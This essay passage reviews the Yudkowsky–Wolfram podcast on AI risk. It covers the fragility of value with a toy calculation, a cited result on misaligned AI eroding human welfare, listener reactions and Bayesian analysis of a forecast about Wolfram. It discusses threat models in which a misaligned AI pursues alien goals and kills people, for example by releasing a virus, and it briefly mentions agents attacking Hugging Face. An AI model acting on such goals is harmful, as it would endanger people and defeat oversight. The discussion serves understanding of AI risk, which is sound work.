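The physics discussion ran into a similar problem. According to the LessWrong writer, Wolfram argued that people largely construct the concept of space, and that thinking a million times faster could break it. Some arithmetic makes this plausible. Light crosses a ten-metre room in about 33 billionths of a second. Our brains are far too slow to notice the delay, so we experience the whole room as existing at one moment. To a mind running a million times faster, the crossing would seem to take a thirtieth of a second, and light from the Moon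 about 15 days. Such a mind might have little use for our idea of "the world right now".

As the LessWrong writer says, we could still judge the actions of an AI with an alien physics in our own frame. In relativity, two observers in relative motion can disagree about the length of a rifle and about which of two distant shots came first, but not about whether a bullet hit somebody. Likewise, if the AI released a virus, people could count the dead using their own physics.

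Alien concepts might make the danger worse, because developers would have to get "keep people alive" into a system that doesn't divide the world into people and other things. Another commenter on the same post listed this kind of translation among several unsolved problems. Suppose developers build an AI to protect certain atoms, which they define as tiny objects without parts, and the AI then discovers that atoms have parts. Nothing in its improved physics fits the old definition, so what it protects from then on depends on design details its developers may never have thought about.

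### How fragile value is

Yudkowsky had already addressed the hopeful view of succession in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagines a critic who would be happy with a galaxy full of agents nothing like us, all absorbed in their own goals, and who thinks it bigoted to want anything else. Yudkowsky replies that he would like such a galaxy too, and has no objection to strange beings with pleasures he can't understand. But he thinks a galaxy will almost certainly be dull unless its inhabitants inherit a good deal from human values.

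Yudkowsky's best example is boredom. A mind with nearly all human values except the desire not to do the same thing over and over might find the single best experience and repeat it until the end of time. Another mind might lack only our concern that somebody should be there to have the experiences, and it could fill the galaxy with clever activity that nobody experiences. He claims that more than one such omission would be this bad, but not that all of them would.

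A toy calculation shows what the claim depends on. Suppose a future has 100 units of resources to divide between pleasure, p, and variety, v, and its worth is

W = p × v

The best division is 50 units each, which gives W = 2,500. An AI that cares only about pleasure sets p = 100 and v = 0, so W = 0. If W were p + v instead, the same AI would lose nothing. So value is fragile in this sense if a future must have several things at once to be good. The example of boredom suggests that it must, since endless repetition of one good experience seems nearly worthless to most people.

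Caring a little about variety can make a large difference. An AI that maximises p × v^0.1 greatly undervalues variety, but it will still spend about 9 units on it and 91 on pleasure. W will then be about 826, a third of the best possible. An AI that maximises p + 0.1v will spend nothing on variety, because each unit does more for its goal when spent on pleasure. The outcome therefore depends on how the AI combines the things it cares about, as well as on what those things are.

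Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a general result of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, people care about several features of the world, and the AI's goal leaves some of them out. Because the features compete for resources, the AI keeps taking from the omitted ones to improve the rest. Under certain conditions, this eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level, even if it rises at first. Two remedies in the model are to limit how far the AI changes the world and to let people keep correcting its goal.

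Katja Grace, an AI researcher, gave a reason for optimism in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Nobody has written down everything that makes a face look human, yet networks trained on photographs generate convincing faces, without routinely omitting features such as the nose. Perhaps an AI could learn human values in the same way, with errors small enough to tolerate. This is a fair point against the idea that developers must list every value by hand, and today's language models have learned from an enormous record of what people care about.

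However, the faces are typical examples of what the network has learned. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they often get something no human would recognise. Roughly learned values might therefore be good enough for an AI that acts as a decent person typically would, but might not be for one that pushes those values as far as possible.

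Even copying a human mind may not be enough. According to the LessWrong writer, Yudkowsky has said he isn't sure his own brain would be aligned if it ran many times faster with more memory. This doubt conflicts with the imaginary critic's assumption that he is defending creatures with four limbs.

### Whether Wolfram welcomed extinction

Zvi Mowshowitz skipped the episode, but wrote in his weekly roundup that, going by a liveblog, Wolfram seemed to be telling Yudkowsky that his preferences were invalid, and that human extinction was good because computation is what matters. Mowshowitz put a question mark after this.

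The accounts of people who did listen support a weaker claim. The LessWrong writer reports that Wolfram wouldn't say everyone dying is bad, but doesn't report that he called it good. In the comments on the roundup, someone who had watched the whole episode thought Wolfram was treating the conversation as a scientific exercise, in which he often felt inclined to agree with something but felt a duty to pick it apart. In Machine Learning Street Talk's description, he acknowledges potential risks, which suggests that he doesn't look forward to them. The stronger claim would need a quotation from the transcript to support it.

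The view would also be strange for Wolfram to hold, given what he has said elsewhere. In *AI & The Future of Civilization*, a conversation published by the online magazine Edge in 2016, he argued that people are special because of the particular history that gave them their purposes, not because they compute. He has often described a box containing a trillion uploaded human souls. From the outside, the electrons moving around in it look much like those in a rock, and the box means something to us because of its connection with human history. If computation alone mattered, the rock would matter as much as the box.

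In his 2023 essay, Wolfram asked how "we humans" would fit into a world with AIs, and he hoped that agreed principles could restrain an AI's drive to win. Neither the question nor the hope suggests he was indifferent to whether people survive.

People can care about things they won't be there to see. Parents buy life insurance, and they would be horrified to learn that their children would die the day after they did. This counts against a case for indifference to extinction that someone could make from Wolfram's ideas. If purposes come from people, then the loss will matter to nobody once everyone is dead. Epicurus argued much the same about a single death, saying that it is nothing to us because we are never there when it has happened.

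## How the exchange ended and how listeners judged it

Wolfram and Yudkowsky talked for more than four hours without reaching agreement. Several listeners wrote about what Wolfram said near the end, and each noticed something different.

### The last minutes

One LessWrong commenter thought that Wolfram had partly conceded. According to this commenter, Wolfram said in his closing remarks that he "could be convinced" and that he now understood Yudkowsky's point better. A second commenter remembered him saying that he couldn't process much of the discussion "in real time". The person who wrote the LessWrong post about the episode remembered Wolfram asking Yudkowsky to firm up his back-of-envelope calculations, because the two didn't share the same intuitions.

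These broadly consistent recollections suggest that Wolfram followed the argument and wanted time to think about it, but didn't yet believe it. That is a smaller concession than the first commenter made it sound, since someone can understand a point better and still reject it. The same commenter found it depressing that someone as clever as Wolfram hadn't properly considered the problem before. This is a little unfair, because he had already discussed human extinction in his 2023 essay. He didn't accept there that a strange goal will normally be a deadly one, and none of these listeners reports that he accepted it at the end of the exchange.

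Wolfram's request for calculations irritated the LessWrong writer, who felt that Yudkowsky had spent three hours trying to firm up those intuitions. But Wolfram seems to have wanted numbers that would settle the question regardless of anyone's intuitions, the way an engineer can show that a bridge will fall from the weight of the traffic and the strength of the beams, without describing other bridges. The request was fair but very hard to meet, because any count of the dangerous goals depends on how you divide up the possible outcomes.

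Yudkowsky's complaint about the forest fire and the definition of "fire" also came towards the end. The commenter who reported it introduced it with "something like", so the wording is approximate. As an argument, it assumes that the danger is already obvious, though it's easy to sympathise with as a complaint about pace. When a danger is unclear, people have to work out what they are seeing before they raise the alarm. Yudkowsky thought the danger was plain, while Wolfram behaved as if that still had to be established. Even the commenter, who sided with Yudkowsky, agreed that words like "agency" and "wanting" needed some defining.

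### Was it worth four hours?

The LessWrong writer found the first hour frustrating because Wolfram kept triumphantly raising points that Yudkowsky had written about at length in 2008. In one example, Yudkowsky says that the universe runs on quarks whatever anyone thinks the laws of physics are, and Wolfram objects that quarks have different masses at different energy scales. The objection is correct but has no bearing on whether AI would kill people. Once Wolfram began asking more relevant questions, the writer enjoyed hearing two clever people try to understand each other. The writer wasn't sure the detours had been a waste, since Wolfram might not have reached those questions without them.

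Even so, the episode changed this listener's views little. They still expected AI to kill everyone and were still unsure why almost every goal would be deadly, the same question Wolfram had got stuck on.

Bill Benzon gave a milder verdict in his blog post *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk*. He had expected Wolfram and Yudkowsky to talk past each other much of the time. He wrote that they did some of that, but worked hard to understand each other as soon as it started. He still found the conversation long and rambling, and had trouble recommending all of it. He thought the material on computation and AI risk would fit into about 2,000 tight words, and suggested that a good student, or perhaps a language model, could write them as an exercise.

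Zvi Mowshowitz skipped the episode on the advice of people on Twitter. He reported the general view that both men had argued in good faith, and said the discussion was worth having but "not the conversation most worth having".

### Obtuse or honest?

Listeners disagreed about why Wolfram asked so many questions. The commenter who remembered the forest fire called him deliberately obtuse, a naive genius who didn't want to play along, and added that smart teenagers talk like that. The commenter who saw the conversation as a scientific exercise thought Wolfram was consciously wearing a "scientific hat". On this view, Wolfram learns by picking things apart, so you can't infer his beliefs from what he questions.

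A commenter on Mowshowitz's newsletter offered better evidence by quoting the exchange. The commenter, who had read all of Yudkowsky's Sequences and followed most of Wolfram's livestreams about physics, wrote to correct the suggestion that Wolfram had welcomed human extinction. In this account, Wolfram asked whether Yudkowsky meant bad from the narrow point of view of humans or in some more objective sense, and Yudkowsky said he meant the former. The commenter quotes Wolfram as replying "I viscerally agree with you", adding that scientifically he had a hard time with a statement that felt spiritual, and saying it would be nice if people could carry on without AIs killing them all.

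If the quotations are accurate, the LessWrong writer was too harsh in suggesting that Yudkowsky couldn't get Wolfram to say that everyone dying is bad. Wolfram said something close to that as a human being but declined to say it as a scientist, and a listener waiting for a plain "yes" could easily have noticed only the refusal. The commenter gives no time stamps, but unlike most of these recollections, the quotations are specific enough to look up in the transcript.

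Some listeners blamed Yudkowsky as well. The forest-fire commenter thought Wolfram was mostly at fault, but also that Yudkowsky's style doesn't persuade people who are new to his ideas. This commenter wrote that Yudkowsky goes on too long about some detail or contrived example when he should be checking that the other speaker is still following. Another said that a conversation like this needs at least one person who can predict how the other will take his words, and that neither man did this well, though Yudkowsky did it better. A third thought that the way Yudkowsky communicates gives people the impression of a rock with "DOOM" written on it, from which they can't learn much because the answer is always the same.

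### An objection that came too late

The newsletter commenter also had the most specific explanation of why the two men didn't make more progress. The commenter thought both accept that today's training methods produce networks that meet their training objective through alien subgoals and rules of thumb that nobody understands. Wolfram sees these as like his cellular automata. They can behave in very complicated ways, but that gives no reason to think they are directed at a goal, and the danger comes from goals. In this account, Yudkowsky didn't respond to this point because he didn't understand it, and Wolfram hadn't made it very clear. They had lost so much time to philosophy that they rushed through it near the end.

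This is a much better objection than the one about quarks. It starts from the premise that training leaves quirks, for which there is good evidence, and raises the question of why a quirk should turn into an aim. Yudkowsky's side has an answer in Soares's argument about long tasks. An hour spent testing the two ideas against each other would have been useful.

Jonas Hallgren, who said he had put at least ten hours of deep work into understanding Wolfram's perspective, thought the problem with the first two hours was that Wolfram took a high-level view and didn't engage much with the human perspective or with questions about what ought to happen. He blamed Wolfram's framework, writing that physicists like Wolfram get very caught up in their own ontology, meaning their account of what kinds of things exist. In Hallgren's summary of Wolfram's ontology, how well an agent can predict the world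 depends on how fast the agent can compute, and no model is better than all the others because each is good for understanding particular things, so the idea of general intelligence starts to look odd.

Hallgren also proposed an alternative to a single superintelligence. He argued that a group working as one organism should outcompete individuals if it models the world better than any of them can. He is optimistic that some groups of people, joined in networks that let them verify whom to trust, could outcompete an individual AI. He gave the idea only a few lines, and he would have to explain why AIs couldn't form such groups too. OpenAI's agents did something like this when they attacked Hugging Face.

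### Whether Wolfram should have read Yudkowsky first

One of the people who wanted Wolfram to prepare has a job interviewing researchers, startup founders and officials, and looks each of them up beforehand, even if only for 15 minutes. They thought Wolfram should at least have skimmed the titles and, ideally, the abstracts of Yudkowsky's main writings, or asked the language model Claude for the highlights. Wolfram could then have answered many of his questions himself, or got through them much faster.

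The commenter with the scientific-hat theory called this bureaucracy, arguing that if everyone had to read up on the other person before a public conversation, there would be fewer of them, and nobody could say how much reading was enough. The commenter also thought many people would get more out of watching Wolfram think the matter through for the first time than out of hearing two informed people start on the finer points. The interviewer admitted that this was a good argument about public discussions, but said they didn't absorb information that way themselves.

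Another commenter liked that Wolfram was unprepared, saying it's hard to learn anything about people by listening to them repeat thoughts they had long ago. The commenter wrote that watching Wolfram's face as he heard some of the arguments for the first time made it easier to predict what he would eventually conclude.

The LessWrong writer partly wished that Yudkowsky had picked someone who had read the Sequences, but doubted it would have helped. Yudkowsky had argued a few years earlier with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who knew the community's ideas thoroughly, and the writer had found that conversation more frustrating in some ways. As the writer remembered it, Ngo seemed to think you could train an AI to make predictions and then safely use them, because the AI would only be predicting. The writer objected that if a dangerous person tells you what to do and you do it, you haven't prevented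 the harm.

Another frustrated listener asked whether Yudkowsky had ever debated a better-prepared optimist. Someone suggested a panel with the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach and debates with the hacker George Hotz and the streamer Destiny, but hadn't watched any of them.

Reading Yudkowsky's work beforehand would probably have saved time, since Wolfram might have reached the subject of goals much sooner if he had known what Yudkowsky means by wanting. But the same advice applies to Yudkowsky. Wolfram's essay on machine learning was already available, and if the newsletter commenter is right, Yudkowsky left a good objection unanswered because he didn't recognise it. The people who thought Wolfram should have read more didn't ask whether Yudkowsky was prepared. Hallgren and the newsletter commenter, who gave the most detailed explanations of what went wrong, had both spent a lot of time on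 Wolfram's ideas.

The newsletter commenter wished the moderator had intervened more often, but said that the first time the moderator tried, both guests made it very clear that he was out of his depth.

### Beyond LessWrong

Most of these verdicts come from readers of LessWrong or Mowshowitz's newsletter, and many of those readers already worried about AI. Benzon wrote on his own blog, but he also posts on LessWrong.

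The episode reached far more people than the roughly one dozen who wrote the reactions in this section. An undated copy of its YouTube page, also titled *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk*, shows 107,650 views and 2,753 likes. Likes don't show which speaker viewers agreed with, and some views will be from people who left early. People who write about a four-hour podcast are unlikely to be typical of those who click on it.

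One LessWrong commenter described Twitter posts saying that Yudkowsky "got destroyed". The posts came from supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible, and the commenter thought the posters clearly hadn't watched any of the discussion. This is an opponent's description of a few posts, so it's poor evidence of what accelerationists in general thought. In its own description, Machine Learning Street Talk credits Wolfram with a "signature measured perspective", but the show was promoting its guest.

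Nobody seems to have polled listeners before and after the conversation, as the organisers of formal debates sometimes do. At the Munk Debate on AI in Toronto in June 2023, 67 per cent of the audience agreed beforehand that AI research poses an existential threat, and 64 per cent agreed afterwards. Without such figures, we can't tell whether the conversation changed listeners' minds or in which direction, because the written reactions are too few and too one-sided. The reactions are more useful for finding where attentive listeners stopped following the argument, since other people can check those passages against the transcript.

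### Afterwards

Yudkowsky seems not to have resented Wolfram's questions about definitions. He later said he had been glad to explain himself, which was kinder than what some of his sympathisers wrote about the same questions.

The commenter who had watched Wolfram's face gave a 20 per cent chance that within 18 months Wolfram would publicly oppose letting ambitious frontier AI research continue, and a 6 per cent chance that he would become more optimistic about AI. The commenter thought it most likely that he would go silent on the issue or remain curious and noncommittal. Another LessWrong commenter doubted that Wolfram would start campaigning to stop AI.

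The commenter based the forecast on Wolfram's character. The commenter thought Wolfram couldn't process everything in real time but was unusually good at slow deliberation, and expected him to keep thinking about it for days and weeks. The commenter guessed that Wolfram would try to reassure himself about his four children and might well fail. The commenter would have said 50 per cent instead of 20 had they found a history of Wolfram taking responsibility for his community, for instance by campaigning against drunk driving, but they found none.

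The 18 months ended in May 2026, and Wolfram does not seem to have publicly opposed frontier research by then. In May 2025 he published a long essay, *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, about what a mind with far more neurons than ours, perhaps an artificial one, might be able to do. The essay treats such minds as a scientific puzzle.

*Future of Science Technology QA LIVESTREAM May 19 2026 Transcript* (2026) records Wolfram answering questions from the public at about the time the forecast expired. He argued that when a language model writes well in his company's programming language, people can understand the result, unlike "gobs of low-level code". This is useful for control, because you may catch a bad program before you run it, but it doesn't reveal the goals of the model that wrote the program. It is also a selling point for his product. Wolfram holds so many of these sessions that a passing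 remark about extinction could easily have gone unnoticed, though a public declaration of the kind in the forecast would have been harder to miss.

So the outcome that the forecaster thought most likely seems to have happened, but this doesn't test the forecast very well. Imagine a sceptic who gave Wolfram only a 2 per cent chance of speaking out. The forecaster gave a probability of 0.80 to his not doing so, and the sceptic gave 0.98. If you had trusted the two equally beforehand, your confidence in the forecaster should now be

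0.80 / (0.80 + 0.98) ≈ 0.45

which is only slightly lower than the 0.50 you started with.

Wolfram's failure to speak out is equally weak evidence of what he privately thinks. The forecaster also gave an 88 per cent chance that he would side with the people trying to stop AI if something forced him to choose and he had plenty of time to think. Suppose that is the chance that he came round in private, and that he would speak out only if he had. Then in 100 cases he comes round and says so in 20, comes round without saying so in 68, and doesn't come round in 12. Learning that he didn't speak out lowers the chance that he came round from 88 per cent to 68/80, or 85 per cent. The 88 may be far too high, since it came from someone who shared Yudkowsky's worry. But if the starting chance is 50 per cent and he is equally ready to speak out once persuaded, it still falls only to about 44 per cent.

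The closest thing to a public answer from Wolfram is the reissue of his 2023 essay that summer. The reissue suggests that he hadn't rejected the essay, though it doesn't prove that he still believes every line.
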